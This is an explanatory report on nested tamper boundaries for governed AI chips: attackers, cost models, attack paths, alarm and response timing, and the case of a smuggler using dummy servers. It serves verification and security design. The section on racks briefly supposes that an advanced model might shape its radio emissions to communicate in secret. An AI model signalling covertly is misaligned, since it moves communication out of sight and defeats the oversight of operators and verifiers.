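# Layered tamper protection for AI hardware: combining chip, server and facility boundaries

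## What tamper boundaries are and whom they must stop

Layered tamper protection places one guarded physical surface inside another, so that anyone trying to reach a piece of hardware has to get through several. A bank does this when it keeps a strongbox in a vault in a guarded building. For AI hardware, the purpose is newer. Developers train the most capable AI models on thousands of specialised chips at once, and governments have begun to attach conditions to those chips. Export licences restrict who may hold them, and proposed treaties would limit what a country may compute with them. These conditions are hard to enforce if the holder can open the machine and remove the part that reports compliance or enforces the limits.

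A tamper boundary is the physical surface inside which hardware should be safe from unauthorised access or change. It needs sensors to detect intrusion, cryptographic keys that an intruder cannot easily take, and people to watch and maintain it. Together with the boundary, these make up a layer. The owner is the company or state that holds the chips, and may also be the attacker. The verifier is the party, such as a regulator or treaty partner, that needs convincing that nobody has tampered with the chips.

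Whether extra nested boundaries around AI chips are worth paying for depends on whether they fail independently. Suppose, for illustration, that an attacker has a one-in-ten chance of getting through each of three layers. If getting through one layer makes getting through the next no likelier, the chance of getting through all three is one in a thousand. But if a single technician holds the door badge, the server key and the code that silences the alarms, an attacker with a one-in-ten chance of bribing that technician has a one-in-ten chance of getting through all three. Engineers call it a common-cause failure when several layers fail through one shared weakness.

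No published system for governed AI chips combines tamper boundaries at the chip, server and facility to stop the chips' own owner from tampering with them. Designers therefore have to borrow from cryptographic hardware, nuclear safeguards and reliability theory.

### From chip to hall

NVIDIA's DGX GB200 is a convenient example because it is a single cabinet that works as one large computer with 72 GPUs, the processors that do the heavy arithmetic of AI. NVIDIA's *Hardware* page for the machine lists 18 compute trays. Each holds four Blackwell GPUs and two Grace CPUs, general-purpose processors that manage the GPUs. Nine switch trays carry traffic among the GPUs over a backplane of copper cables. The rest of the cabinet holds power shelves, management switches, a bar that distributes current and pipes for liquid cooling. The later GB300 also has 72 GPUs and 36 CPUs, according to NVIDIA.

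The smallest boundary worth drawing is around the package, the housing that holds one GPU and its fast memory. Model data moves between the processor and memory inside the package, and any data that leaves it needs encryption. The next boundary is around the server, here a compute tray, which holds four GPUs, their CPUs, the network cards and the wiring between them. A boundary around the rack encloses all 72 GPUs and the copper backplane, so traffic among those GPUs never crosses it, but the optical cables to other racks do. A boundary around the hall, meaning the room or building, encloses the racks, the cabling between them and the people who work there.

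*Technical Options for Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (Petrie and Aarne, 2025), a study of how to build rule-checking hardware into AI chips, treats all of these as possible places for a "secure enclosure", with the whole data centre as the extreme case. Petrie and Aarne see a use for more than one enclosure at a time. Altering the logic on a chip would probably take laboratory equipment such as a focused ion beam machine, which cuts and deposits material at microscopic scale. A larger enclosure around the chip makes such equipment harder to use. This is the basic argument for nesting boundaries, and it depends on the attacker not being able to get through the outer one easily.

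None of these boundaries can be completely sealed, because power, data and heat must cross them. Petrie and Aarne put the heat at up to 1,200 watts per chip in the Blackwell generation. Technicians must also be able to get inside. When Meta trained its Llama 3 model on 16,000 GPUs, the run was interrupted 466 times in 54 days, and Meta attributed 78% of the unexpected interruptions to hardware problems. The more chips a boundary encloses, the more often someone has a legitimate reason to open it.

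### Resisting, marking and responding

Protection at any of these scales can be tamper-resistant, tamper-evident or tamper-responsive. A tamper-resistant enclosure is hard to open or alter. Breaking in takes time and equipment, but may go undetected. A tamper-evident enclosure may be easy to open, but opening it leaves a mark that an inspector can find. The numbered seal on an electricity meter works this way, but only if an inspector checks it. A tamper-responsive enclosure detects an intrusion and responds immediately. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025) describes one that, if tampered with, would wipe the chip's secrets, including the key it uses to sign its reports. It could also permanently disable the chip by blowing many microscopic fuses.

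Tamper-response sensors need a battery to keep working when somebody cuts the power, and a false alarm may destroy an expensive chip. Tamper-evident enclosures need neither a battery nor a self-destruct mechanism, so Petrie and Aarne expect them to be quicker to build. The word "tamper-proof" appears often in this literature, usually as an aspiration. Petrie and Aarne judge that a state could probably defeat the best enclosures now available.

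The choice between tamper evidence and tamper response depends on what the verifier wants to know. A reliable mark of tampering is enough to check whether the owner followed the rules last year, because the verifier can act on it afterwards. But an owner who has decided to break a promise about next year will not care about leaving marks, so the enclosure has to disable the chip before the owner can remove the controls.

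Much of this hardware exists to protect *attestation*, a device's signed statement about its identity and the software it runs. *Double Blind Evals* (2026), a paper on confidential testing of AI models, explains how the signature is produced. The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip, and the chip derives a private key from them. The manufacturer publishes a certificate for the matching public key. When the chip starts, it measures the software it loads and signs the result, and anyone can check that signature against the certificate. The secret numbers and the private key are the *root of trust*, the component on which every later check depends. The root of trust is broken if the secrets leak or the manufacturer mishandles the keys behind its certificates.

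Someone who has copied the private key can sign a clean report on any computer, whatever the real chip is doing, so a valid signature counts as evidence only while the boundary around the key holds. But *Research Directions for Verifiable Crypto-Physically Secure TEEs* (2024) points out that today's trusted execution environments, the protected areas in processors that produce attestations, rest on the assumption that nobody with physical access will attack them. *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), a draft standard for guarding AI laboratories against foreign states, likewise notes that the makers of commercial AI chips leave physical attacks out of their threat models.

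### Four attackers

The most familiar attacker is an outside thief who wants a model's weights (the numbers that training produces and that make up the model) or other trade secrets. Thiergart and colleagues plan for a theft operation comparable to 1,000 people with skills years ahead of public knowledge and a budget of up to $1 billion. An insider, such as a technician or engineer, wants similar things but has a badge, may already be past the outer boundaries, and may know when the alarms are under repair.

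The other two attackers own the chips. One is what Petrie and Aarne call a *covert* adversary, who will break the rules only if the breach can stay hidden. They expect a company in this position to involve few people for fear of whistleblowers. It might tamper with a handful of devices and report them lost before an inspection. They cite the Volkswagen emissions fraud, which involved dozens of employees, as one of the larger known cases of this kind of deception. The other attacker is a state cheating on a treaty, which could assign hundreds of specialists. It might also help design the protective hardware and plant a weakness there years in advance.

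The last attacker is a state that breaks an agreement openly. It doesn't need secrecy and might assign thousands of experts to remove the controls. Seals and surprise inspections don't stop it, though they may give other countries early warning.

CNAS's *Secure, Governable Chips* (2024), an early and influential report from a Washington think tank, distinguishes settings where users are minimally, covertly or openly adversarial, and proposes a staged rollout. Firmware updates with an early form of operating licence would come first. Tamper-evident chips would follow, and could be secure enough where occasional physical inspections were possible. Later generations would be hardened further to make inspections less important. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) instead classifies attackers by their resources. Commercial firms mostly look for flaws in firmware and licence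 checks. Well-funded non-state groups can also carry out selective physical attacks, such as reading secrets from a chip's power use or disturbing its voltage at a critical moment. States have laboratories that can take a chip apart and edit its circuits.

A designer needs to rate attackers on both scales, resources and fear of discovery, because one doesn't reliably predict the other. A rich state may be desperate to avoid discovery, while a smuggler with modest means may not care about it once the chips are out of reach. The attacker's resources determine how hard the enclosure must be to open, and their fear of discovery determines whether the risk of leaving a mark on it will deter them.

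### One device or thousands

The number of devices an attacker must defeat also depends on the attacker's goal. Petrie and Aarne observe that stealing sensitive data might take a single compromised device, while escaping a licensing restriction might take thousands or millions. One leak is enough to expose a secret, but a licence that limits large training runs still works if the owner removes the restriction from three chips.

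A large model is spread over many chips, so a single device holds only a share of the weights. Opening one device may still reveal much more than its own memory, because chips constantly exchange data. In the encrypted network that Petrie and Aarne sketch, each chip encrypts what it sends with one key and gives that key to every approved recipient. An attacker who breaks into one recipient can then read the traffic of all the chips that send to it.

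At the other end, in two published training runs, the Chinese company DeepSeek used 2,048 GPUs for V3 and Meta used 16,000 for Llama 3. Both ran on older machines, but if the same numbers of GPUs sat in 72-chip racks in a single hall, an attacker who wanted all of them would face the following counts.

| Boundary | GPUs inside each | To open for 2,048 GPUs | To open for 16,000 GPUs |
|---|---|---|---|
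| Package | 1 | 2,048 | 16,000 |
| Server (compute tray) | 4 | 512 | 4,000 |
| Rack | 72 | 29 | 223 |
| Hall | all | 1 | 1 |

An attacker has to breach a hall only once to reach all the chips in it, but has to open each chip's package separately. The cost of an attack can be written as *F* + *n* × *c*, where *F* is the cost of finding a method that works, *n* is the number of enclosures to open and *c* is the cost of opening each one. With invented figures of $50 million for *F* and $50,000 for *c*, opening one package costs $50.05 million and opening 16,000 costs $850 million. Finding the method is therefore almost the whole expense for a thief of secrets, who needs to open only one package, while most of the expense for an owner who wants to escape a usage limit comes from opening thousands.

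That changes if the attacker finds a class break, a flaw that works on every device of the same design. Thousands of identical enclosures add much to the attacker's costs only if each needs separate work. If a class break brings *c* down to $50, attacking all 16,000 packages costs $50.8 million, barely more than attacking one.

Researchers disagree about whether a state would tamper with large numbers of chips one at a time. Ansari argues that editing or probing thousands of chips individually is economically implausible even for very capable attackers. He sees a more serious danger in a state inserting a backdoor during design, manufacture or packaging, which would affect an entire production run. Petrie and Aarne are less sure. They can imagine a state that has found a hardware weakness setting up a systematic process to disable the controls on chip after chip. They say the outcome depends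 on the success rate, the equipment available and the time each chip takes, and that the cost per device is hard to estimate. Without measured costs, Ansari's conclusion is too firm, at least for a state acting openly, which can run this process at full speed, whereas a state cheating covertly must also hide it.

Tampering is also easier to detect when the owner alters many chips. For example, if an inspector examines 100 chips chosen at random from 16,000 and always recognises tampering, the chance of finding an altered chip is about 0.6% if the owner has altered one and above 99.9% if the owner has altered 1,600. Imperfect seals can therefore be adequate against mass tampering even when they are nearly useless against the theft of one secret. The calculation fails if the owner can declare the altered chips lost, so the verifier has to treat missing chips as suspect.

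### How secure is secure enough

All of these authors accept imperfect protection. Petrie and Aarne consider a system secure enough when, for most actors in most circumstances, circumventing it costs more than it brings in. In the terms used above, an attack is worthwhile only if its benefit exceeds *F* + *n* × *c* + *q* × *L*, where *q* is the chance of getting caught and *L* is what the attacker then loses. A harder enclosure raises the first two terms. Inspections, intelligence work and rewards for whistleblowers raise *q*, and sanctions raise *L*.

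Ansari applies the same reasoning differently to different attackers. Against firms and non-state groups, the hardware should make cheating more expensive than compliance. Against states, it should at least leave evidence of cheating. This goal is modeled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, whose inspectors check that countries do not divert nuclear material to weapons. It makes sense for a state that wants to look compliant, but a state that has announced its withdrawal from an agreement faces no further penalty for getting caught, so only the physical difficulty of the attack remains as a deterrent.

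Another weakness of the standard is that the benefit may be enormous and nobody can measure it in advance. A government that believes advanced AI will settle its military position may spend far more than would make commercial sense. Petrie and Aarne offer the Biological Weapons Convention as an example of imperfect verification that still made cheating harder. This is a poor example, because the convention has no inspection regime of its own and the Soviet Union ran a very large secret weapons programme while a party to it.

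### Who controls each layer

How hard a boundary is to get through also depends on who is trying, and for the outer boundaries this matters more than how they are built. Thiergart and colleagues specify a formidable facility, with walls, floor and ceiling that form a continuous barrier. Every entrance is a mantrap, a small chamber with interlocking doors that admits one authorised person at a time. Two cleared people must be present whenever anyone is inside, and anyone without clearance needs a constant escort. Guards must answer an alarm within 5 or 15 minutes, depending on how the site stores its protected material. The racks that handle the most valuable models have their own shielded enclosures.

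The facility's owner controls all of these protections. The draft makes the organisation's chief security officer, or a site security manager, the authority who certifies the facility, and it replaces a government security clearance with the organisation's own vetting. This is reasonable for the draft's purpose, since an AI laboratory has every motive to keep foreign spies away from its models. But the protections fail if the laboratory, or the state behind it, wants to tamper with the chips. The guards will open the door when their employer tells them to, the two cleared people are the laboratory's own staff, and the camera recordings are stored on its own servers. The term for getting into the hall then falls to zero in the cost formula, and a verifier who still counts the hall as a layer overestimates the protection.

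A US criminal case shows how this can look in practice. In March 2026 the US Department of Justice's *Three Charged with Conspiring to Unlawfully Divert Cutting Edge U.S. Artificial Intelligence* announced an indictment over about $2.5 billion worth of servers that a company in Southeast Asia had bought in 2024 and 2025. Prosecutors allege that many of these went on to China without a licence. To satisfy the manufacturer's auditors, the defendants allegedly set out thousands of non-working dummy servers where the company was supposed to be storing the real ones. Before a later inspection by the US Department of Commerce, two men allegedly used a hair dryer to move labels and serial-number stickers onto the dummies and their boxes. Tom's Hardware's *Super Micro smuggling co-conspirator pleads guilty to sending AI chips to China* later reported that a broker had admitted breaking the export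 rules, while the co-founder of the server manufacturer denied the charges.

The buyer rented the warehouse and had time to prepare it. The inspectors relied on stickers, which can be attached to any device. Surveillance cameras recorded the relabelling, but such footage protects a verifier only if it reaches the verifier before the owner can withhold it. Requiring a fresh signature from each chip would have exposed the replicas, since a dummy has no key. But the signature alone would not have shown that the chip was in that warehouse, because a real chip in China could have produced it and sent it over a network.

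Cameras, guards and locked doors protect against a cheating owner to the extent that the verifier controls them or can check them independently. Petrie and Aarne suggest adapting the seals and round-the-clock cameras that inspectors use for nuclear material, and note that data centres typically have cameras already. Those existing cameras are useful to the verifier only if the owner cannot switch them off, replay old footage or choose which recordings to hand over. Similarly, a locked rack keeps out visitors but not an owner who holds the key.

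A chip leaves the factory with its secrets already inside the package, so its owner never has control of them. This is the main reason to want a strong boundary around the package. But the manufacturer did control the chip and holds the keys behind its certificates, and a government may have influence over the manufacturer. Petrie and colleagues therefore want all parties to an agreement to be able to monitor the supply chain of the enclosures and of the processors that check the rules. Without that monitoring, a country that buys its rival's chips has little more reason to trust the package than the rival has to trust the buyer's guards.

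## Give each boundary a job: package, server or rack, and hall

No single boundary stops every attack, so a designer has to decide what each one is for, what it must let through, and what it leaves to the others. For example, a guarded door doesn't help if a chip left the factory with a backdoor, and someone can still tap a network cable when the silicon is shielded.

The draft standard by Thiergart and colleagues comes closest to a written specification for all three scales. They want AI laboratories to require tamper protection in their chip purchase contracts and to keep the machines that handle the most valuable models in shielded racks, inside rooms built to ICD 705, the US government's rules for rooms that hold intelligence material. They concentrate on measures that take years to prepare, because chip designers must add security features before a design goes to the factory and a finished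 hall is hard to rebuild. A treaty would have to change who runs each layer, but it could use much of the same hardware.

### The package

The package should keep keys and unencrypted data in a space so small that reaching them takes laboratory equipment. *Titanium hardware security architecture* (2024) describes how Google sets the security perimeter in its own data centres at the silicon package and treats every circuit board, connector and cable outside it as untrusted. A wire between two components is an obvious place for an attacker to intercept data. Google also builds a root of trust into the processor's silicon, because a separate security chip has to communicate across the board, where an attacker can interfere.

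Short signal paths matter most for memory, which carries the heaviest traffic. Petrie and Aarne put the flow between NVIDIA's H100 GPU and its memory at about 3 terabytes a second. Traffic to neighbouring GPUs runs at up to 900 gigabytes a second, and traffic towards the wider network at 128. They roughly estimate that encrypting these three flows would take computing power equal to 11%, 3% and 0.5% of the chip's own, respectively. A package that contains the memory can avoid the largest of these computing loads. AMD made a related argument at the 2026 Hot Chips conference, according to ServeTheHome, saying that memory inside the package gives an attacker less to target, though AMD still encrypts that memory.

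The encryption is a sensible precaution, because the inside of a package is not always safe. Some AMD chips consist of several pieces of silicon, called dies, joined in one package. The designers treated the links between the dies as internal and assumed the package would protect them. But according to AMD's *Design Advisory for 7 Series, UltraScale/UltraScale+ Stacked Silicon Interconnect (SSIT) Devices*, someone who takes the package apart and reaches those links can read the device's configuration unencrypted. AMD believes it has a mitigation.

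The back of the silicon is another weak point. Most high-performance chips sit face down, with their wiring towards the board, so laboratory instruments can observe or disturb the circuits from behind. In November 2026 AMD announced a range of chips that guard this side. TechPowerUp's *AMD Advances Built-in Protection from Physical Attacks for Security-Critical Systems*, which carries the company's press release, describes a second die of sensors bonded across the whole back of the computing die. The chip will not start if the sensing die has been tampered with or removed. Further detectors monitor the supply voltage for deliberate disturbances, including those on two supply lines at once. *AMD launches tamper-resistant Versal chips for security* (Sugue, 2026) lists the intended buyers as defence, critical infrastructure, data-centre networking and financial technology. AMD expects to ship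 samples in the second half of 2027 and start production in the first half of 2028.

These Versal devices are far slower than the chips a treaty would govern. The fastest performs 369 trillion simple operations a second, less than a fifth of the figure Petrie and Aarne use for the H100. Heat is a bigger obstacle. A large GPU loses most of its heat through the back of the silicon, the side the sensing die would cover, and Petrie and Aarne note that any barrier between a chip and its cooler must be very thin and conduct heat very well. AMD's announcement gives no figure for how much heat its stacked dies can pass. The technique looks better suited, at least at first, to a small companion processor that checks whether the GPU is following the rules.

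Without such a shield, the package depends heavily on the boundaries around it. AMD's *Optical Side-Channel Probing of the Internal Configuration Access Port* concerns a laboratory attack on an older family of its chips. AMD says those chips were never meant to withstand unrestricted access to the back of the die. It leaves part of the protection to whoever builds the server and the hall, advising customers to keep the systems physically secure and, where the risk is high, to consider tamper-evident or tamper-responsive enclosures.

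### Authorisation blocks inside the chip

*Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes spreading the protection through the chip itself, with thousands of small authorisation blocks scattered among the computing circuits. Each block would control a simple function that the chip can't work without, such as sending a packet of data left or right.

Every block keeps a usage allowance, which starts at zero when the chip powers on. The block generates a random number and sends it to an outside authoriser, which might be a regulator or a group of governments. If the authoriser approves, it signs a licence for that number. The block checks the signature and tops up its allowance, which then falls by one with each operation. When the allowance reaches zero, the block stops performing its function and the chip's results become useless. An old licence can't be reused, because the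 next random number will be different. Petrie estimates that each block needs fewer than 40,000 transistors, so 10,000 blocks would use about 400 million, or 0.5% of the 80 billion in an H100.

In the main design, the blocks store only a public key, which can be used to check a licence but not to forge one, so scanning the chip yields nothing useful. An attacker would have to disable most of the blocks without damaging the circuits beside them. The defence is aimed at a covert effort to unlock 10,000 chips or more, and a state working openly is the harder case. It doesn't protect a model's weights or the key that signs attestations, which still need a tamper boundary.

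A flaw in the block design would be a class break, because every block on every chip would share it. Petrie proposes mixing several designs that rely on different cryptography with some that use none. Theft of the authoriser's signing key would be worse, because the thief could license any chip that accepts that key, even without physical access to the chip.

Ansari compares the blocks with a single rule-checking processor in a sealed enclosure. The blocks provide redundancy but lie exposed across the chip, with no single boundary around them. The enclosed processor is easier to harden but is a single point of failure. Ansari prefers it for international agreements, but a designer could use both, and Petrie lists enclosures among the countermeasures for his blocks. In a chip with both, the enclosure would protect the secrets, and the blocks would keep the chip from running freely if somebody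 broke the enclosure.

Neither idea removes the need for outer layers, because a package in an attacker's laboratory has to resist attack indefinitely. Ledger Donjon's *Photon-Emission-Guided Laser Fault Injection Enables RP2350 Secure Debug* (2026) describes an attack that defeated protections on a small commercial microcontroller, using about $250,000 of equipment, after destructive preparation of the chip. An AI chip is much larger and has finer features, so attacking one could cost far more. But laboratory equipment is reusable, and $250,000 is trivial for a state.

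### The server and the rack

An enclosure around a server or rack is meant to keep tools away from the packages and detect attempts to reach them. For example, its walls can contain a fine conductive mesh whose electrical properties change when someone cuts it. Petrie and Aarne expect larger enclosures to be quicker to design than chip-sized ones because they don't have to fit a particular chip closely, and quicker still if they match the standard dimensions of a tray or rack.

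Cooling affects much of the design. Air-cooled machines need openings, which could also let in a probe. Petrie and Aarne suggest filling them with metal-coated foam, which lets air through but leaves no straight path into the enclosure. Radio sensors could check that the foam keeps its exact shape. With liquid cooling, the pipes could pass through a similar barrier, or the coolant could circulate in a closed loop inside the enclosure and transfer its heat at the wall, so that no coolant crosses the boundary. The closed loop looks cleaner, but nobody has shown it working on a governed AI machine.

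Data also has to cross the boundary. Petrie and Aarne would route all of it through one component, which they call an *interlock*. It sits between the GPUs and the network, encrypts outgoing data, and can monitor or block incoming data. They think the network card is a good candidate because it already handles this traffic and another manufacturer can supply a replacement. But it can monitor only the traffic that reaches it, so it would miss data that GPUs exchange over a separate high-speed link.

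Google's server layer is more ordinary. Google designs its own circuit boards without debugging ports or unneeded connectors, and the board signals when somebody plugs in or removes a device. A machine whose attestation doesn't match what Google expects cannot join the working fleet. These measures guard against tampering by a technician who has a legitimate reason to be alone with a server for a few minutes. They work because Google checks the attestation on central systems that the technician doesn't control. For governed chips, the verifier would have to check the attestation.

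Thiergart and colleagues give the rack a different job, which is to contain radio signals. Computers leak faint signals that a spy with an antenna may be able to interpret, and an advanced model might shape them to communicate in secret. The draft therefore calls for racks that weaken these signals by 100 decibels, a factor of ten billion in power, from 1 kilohertz to 10 gigahertz. Shielding alone would not reveal that someone with the key had opened the rack, so the rack would also need seals or sensors to serve as a tamper boundary. Thiergart and colleagues have not settled whether racks need the full 100 decibels, or whether the most sensitive systems should have their own rack, room or building.

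Putting more chips inside one enclosure leaves fewer boundaries to build and inspect, but increases the damage from a breach. A hall of sealed racks has far fewer boundaries than a hall of sealed servers, but each break-in reaches 72 GPUs instead of the four in a tray, and a larger surface has more room for flaws. If the enclosure destroys its contents when it detects an intrusion, the loss also grows in proportion to the number of GPUs inside. At a hypothetical price of $40,000 per GPU, an alarm would cost $160,000 for a tray and $2.88 million for a rack, even if it was false.

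Enclosing a whole rack also makes repairs riskier, because replacing one failed GPU exposes the 71 healthy ones too. Petrie and Aarne would prefer never to reopen a closed enclosure, and suggest installing spare chips so that the machine keeps working as some fail. This is easier in NVIDIA's 72-GPU machine, where every GPU connects through central switches, than in a grid of chips like Google's TPUs, where a dead chip disrupts its neighbours' traffic.

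The best argument for using the rack as a boundary is that it encloses the fast links among the GPUs. Sealing each tray gives better protection if the chips can encrypt those links themselves, as Thiergart and colleagues want. Otherwise, the rack is the smallest boundary that can protect them.

In either case, the enclosure is unlikely to hold for long against someone who has power tools and isn't afraid of being interrupted. It delays the intruder and reports the intrusion, but someone outside has to act on the report.

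### The hall

The hall controls who gets near the machines, what they carry, and how long they can work unnoticed. Thiergart and colleagues want fences and building checks outside the protected room, so that an intruder is more likely to be spotted before reaching its wall. Sensors cover the entry points, and motion detectors cover the interior. The room has no windows unless safety rules require them. Ducts for air, power and fire suppression must not leave a gap that somebody could use. Equipment on the power supply prevents an eavesdropper from using the current draw to learn about the computation.

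In the draft, the hall also limits the flow of data. The protected network has no connection to the internet, and hardware caps the rate at which data can leave the machines that hold a model's weights. If the weights fill one terabyte, for example, copying them out would take 11.6 days at a cap of one megabyte a second and more than three years at ten kilobytes a second. The draft does not specify a rate. The method works even if nobody notices the theft, but only when the weights are much larger than the output that legitimately has to leave.

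Treaty proposals use the hall differently, as a place where the verifier can have its own people and instruments. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would require continuous verification at declared sites through some combination of inspectors, tamper-proof cameras, mechanisms on the chips, and measurements of power, heat and network traffic. If these can't give enough assurance, the draft requires the chips to be switched off and inspectors to keep checking that they stay off.

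*How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) compares eight proposals of this sort. Seven include on-site inspectors, five include tamper-proof cameras, four include some form of on-chip verification, and only one requires countries to gather their chips into monitored facilities. Koopmanschap and Barten consider a regime with all these elements technically sufficient to stop violations at monitored sites, mainly because someone can, in the worst case, cut the power to a whole facility from a single point. This works while the operator cooperates or the verifier controls the power switch. A state that has decided to break the agreement can expel the inspectors and restore the power, leaving only the layers around the chips. Securing a hall also doesn't protect chips that never enter it. According to the paper, satellites can reliably find undeclared sites above about 10 megawatts,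 enough for some 10,000 H100-class chips, but may miss smaller ones.

Security against spies and openness to inspectors conflict in several places. The draft standard requires escorts for people without clearance and bans wireless devices from the protected rooms, but a foreign inspector would want to move about freely and install a camera that sends its pictures home. Petrie's authorisation blocks raise a smaller version of this conflict. Each round of licence requests sends about 10 kilobytes out of a chip, and the operator of an isolated network may worry about what else the messages contain. Petrie suggests carrying them on physical storage devices if necessary. Both sides need to agree on such channels before the hall is built, because any opening added later would breach a boundary that has already been certified.

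### Which layers an attack has to cross

Google's document lists attackers, their targets and their entry points, then gives the company's defence against each. A designer of governed hardware can do the same with attack paths, the sequences of steps that lead from outside to the attacker's goal. The table below assumes an attacker who doesn't control the hall.

| Attack path | Package | Server or rack | Hall | Physical boundaries to breach |
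|---|---|---|---|---|
| Malicious firmware sent over the network | Can reject unsigned firmware | No obstacle | Can cap outgoing data | 0 |
| Backdoor added in design or manufacture | Flaw already inside | Flaw already inside | Flaw already inside | 0 |
| Fake chip swapped in during shipping | Fake lacks the genuine key | Not yet closed | Staff can test deliveries | 0 |
| Cable tapped between racks | Can encrypt the data first | Cable lies outside | Attacker must get in | 1 |
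| Technician misuses a repair visit | Still closed | Opened with permission | Entered with permission | 1 |
| Chip taken away for laboratory work | Opened later, elsewhere | Attacker must open it | Attacker must get in and out | 3 |
| Signing key stolen from the licence authoriser | Accepts forged licences | No obstacle | No obstacle | 0 |

A layer protects only against attacks that have to pass through it. Locks and mesh do not stop an attacker who comes in over the network, so the chip has to check its own firmware. Thiergart and colleagues want chips to reject any firmware the manufacturer has not signed, even when the attacker fully controls the host computer. They stress this because firmware runs the other protections. An attacker who can replace it can switch off attestation and encryption without breaking any seal. The cap on outgoing data would still slow the theft of a model, but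 it would do nothing to stop an owner who installed replacement firmware to train a forbidden one.

Supply-chain attacks also avoid the boundaries because they happen before anyone closes them. A signature check exposes a fake chip, as it would have exposed the dummy servers, but a genuine chip with a backdoor passes because its key and certificate are valid. People therefore have to inspect the chips before the boundaries are closed. Thiergart and colleagues propose that buyers test a sample of chips before accepting delivery and examine critical parts with X-rays and material analysis. Petrie proposes taking apart a random sample of finished chips and comparing images of the circuits with the approved design. The comparison can expose a change made to a whole production run but will probably miss one made to a few chips.

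Nested boundaries give the most protection against someone who steals a chip to work on it in a laboratory, because the thief has to enter the hall, open the rack and server, get out again, and then defeat the package. Petrie's blocks would also hinder a thief who wants to use the chip, because unplugging it resets every allowance to zero, but they would not stop one who wants to read a secret from it.

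An attacker who can choose a path will take the least protected one. Three strong boundaries against theft help little if the attacker can reach the same goal through a firmware update, so money for a fourth would be better spent on the rows of the table that contain a zero. The designer also needs a separate table for each attacker. When the attacker is the owner and runs the hall, the entries in the hall column disappear, and those in the server column may too if the owner's staff hold the keys.

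### Detection, delay and response

On the paths that do cross physical boundaries, the defence has to detect the attack, slow the attacker down and stop the attack before it succeeds. If the alarm comes at time *a*, the response takes *r* and the attacker reaches the goal at time *g*, the defence works when *a* + *r* is less than *g*. A barrier only postpones the loss unless an alarm triggers a response, and it must delay the attacker after the alarm for long enough for that response to work.

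Suppose an intruder sets off an alarm on entering the hall at minute 0, opens the rack at minute 5 and the server at minute 15, and then needs three hours with portable equipment to open the package, at minute 195. These numbers are mostly invented, but the guards' response time of 15 minutes is the longer of the two in the draft standard. The guards reach the hall just as the server is opened, 180 minutes before the intruder could open the package. They would have less time if the alarm came from a later boundary.

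| First alarm | Alarm (minute) | Guards arrive (minute) | Margin before the package opens |
|---|---|---|---|
| On entering the hall | 0 | 15 | 180 minutes |
| On opening the rack | 5 | 20 | 175 minutes |
| On opening the server | 15 | 30 | 165 minutes |
| On opening the package | 195 | 210 | 15 minutes too late |

In this example, the package supplies most of the delay and the hall gives the earliest warning. The inner alarms are useful as backups. If the hall's sensor fails but the rack's works, the guards still arrive in time. If the only alarm is in the package and sounds when the package opens, the guards come too late, however strong the package was.

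The 180-minute margin also assumes that the intruder works on site. If they instead pull the server from the rack and leave the building at minute 12, the guards find an empty slot at minute 15, and the three hours of work on the package happen out of their reach. To protect against theft, the designer should compare the response time with the time it takes to leave, and make leaving slow. Under the draft's shorter limit of 5 minutes, guards would arrive in time to catch this thief. That limit applies when protected material is outside approved containers, and the longer limit applies when it is locked inside them. A running GPU's data is always in use, so the 5-minute limit seems to fit better unless the authorities accept a locked rack as a container.

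An alarm inside the package needs an automatic response, such as erasing the keys, that is faster than the attack. Petrie and Aarne put the reaction time of active sensors at close to a millisecond. AMD's *Undervoltage-based Static Side-channel Attacks (“Chypnosis”) on FPGAs* reports that on one older family of its chips, academic researchers could disturb the power supply so quickly that the built-in monitor failed to clear the memory in time. An outer boundary that detected the intruder minutes earlier could have triggered the erasure before the attack began.

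If the guards work for the attacker, the hall alarm still sounds at minute 0, but nobody comes, and the package opens at minute 195. The response has to come from someone the attacker doesn't control. If the alarm reaches the verifier, and its inspectors need 72 hours to arrive (another invented figure), they get there at minute 4,320. The attacker reaches the package at minute 15, so it must hold for 4,305 minutes, about 24 times the three hours it lasts in the example. An attacker who can also block the alarm gains even more time. To guard against lost alarms, Petrie and Aarne propose that every chip send a regular "all OK" signal, so that a missing signal prompts an investigation.

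The verifier can respond faster by refusing to renew the chips' licences, which doesn't require anyone to travel. This is still slow by the standards of the example, because an attacker could use the chips until the current licence ran out. Petrie suggests licences that last for days, so that a broken network connection doesn't stop legitimate work. A few days of forbidden training may be tolerable under a treaty that limits runs lasting months, but only the response inside the enclosure is fast enough to prevent someone from stealing a key or copying a model.

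## Work out whether the layers would fail together

Giving each layer a job helps little if an attacker who beats one layer would probably beat the rest. Advocates of layered protection for AI chips have mostly assumed, without testing it, that their layers fail independently.

In *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development*, O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues (2025) recommend layered protection, which they call defence in depth. Their advice came out of a workshop of researchers in hardware security, machine learning and policy. They also suggest interlocking the protections, so that each checks the others and can trigger their responses, which would prevent an attacker from studying them one at a time.

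That would slow the attacker's research, but every interlock also connects layers. If the controller of a server's alarm mesh can make the chips inside erase their keys, a fault in that controller can ruin healthy chips. If it can also make the chips ignore an alarm, whoever takes over the controller can defeat both layers. An interlock is safer if it lets one layer trigger another's response but never cancel it.

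Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025), in *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, go further and describe six "largely independent" ways for states to check each other's compliance. They call each one a layer, although most involve no tamper boundary:

- security features inside the AI chips
- taps that read the network traffic between chips
- sensors that measure quantities such as power draw
- whistleblower programmes
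- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

Each layer is meant to be able to verify compliance on its own, including whether a declared training run happened as described and whether a country has hidden data centres.

Baker and colleagues base this on a literature review, 18 expert interviews and their own analysis. Nobody has measured how often the six would fail together. They are partly independent, because a verifier who relies on features inside the chips has to trust whoever designed and made them, whereas the parties to a treaty could design the taps and sensors jointly and add them to existing machines.

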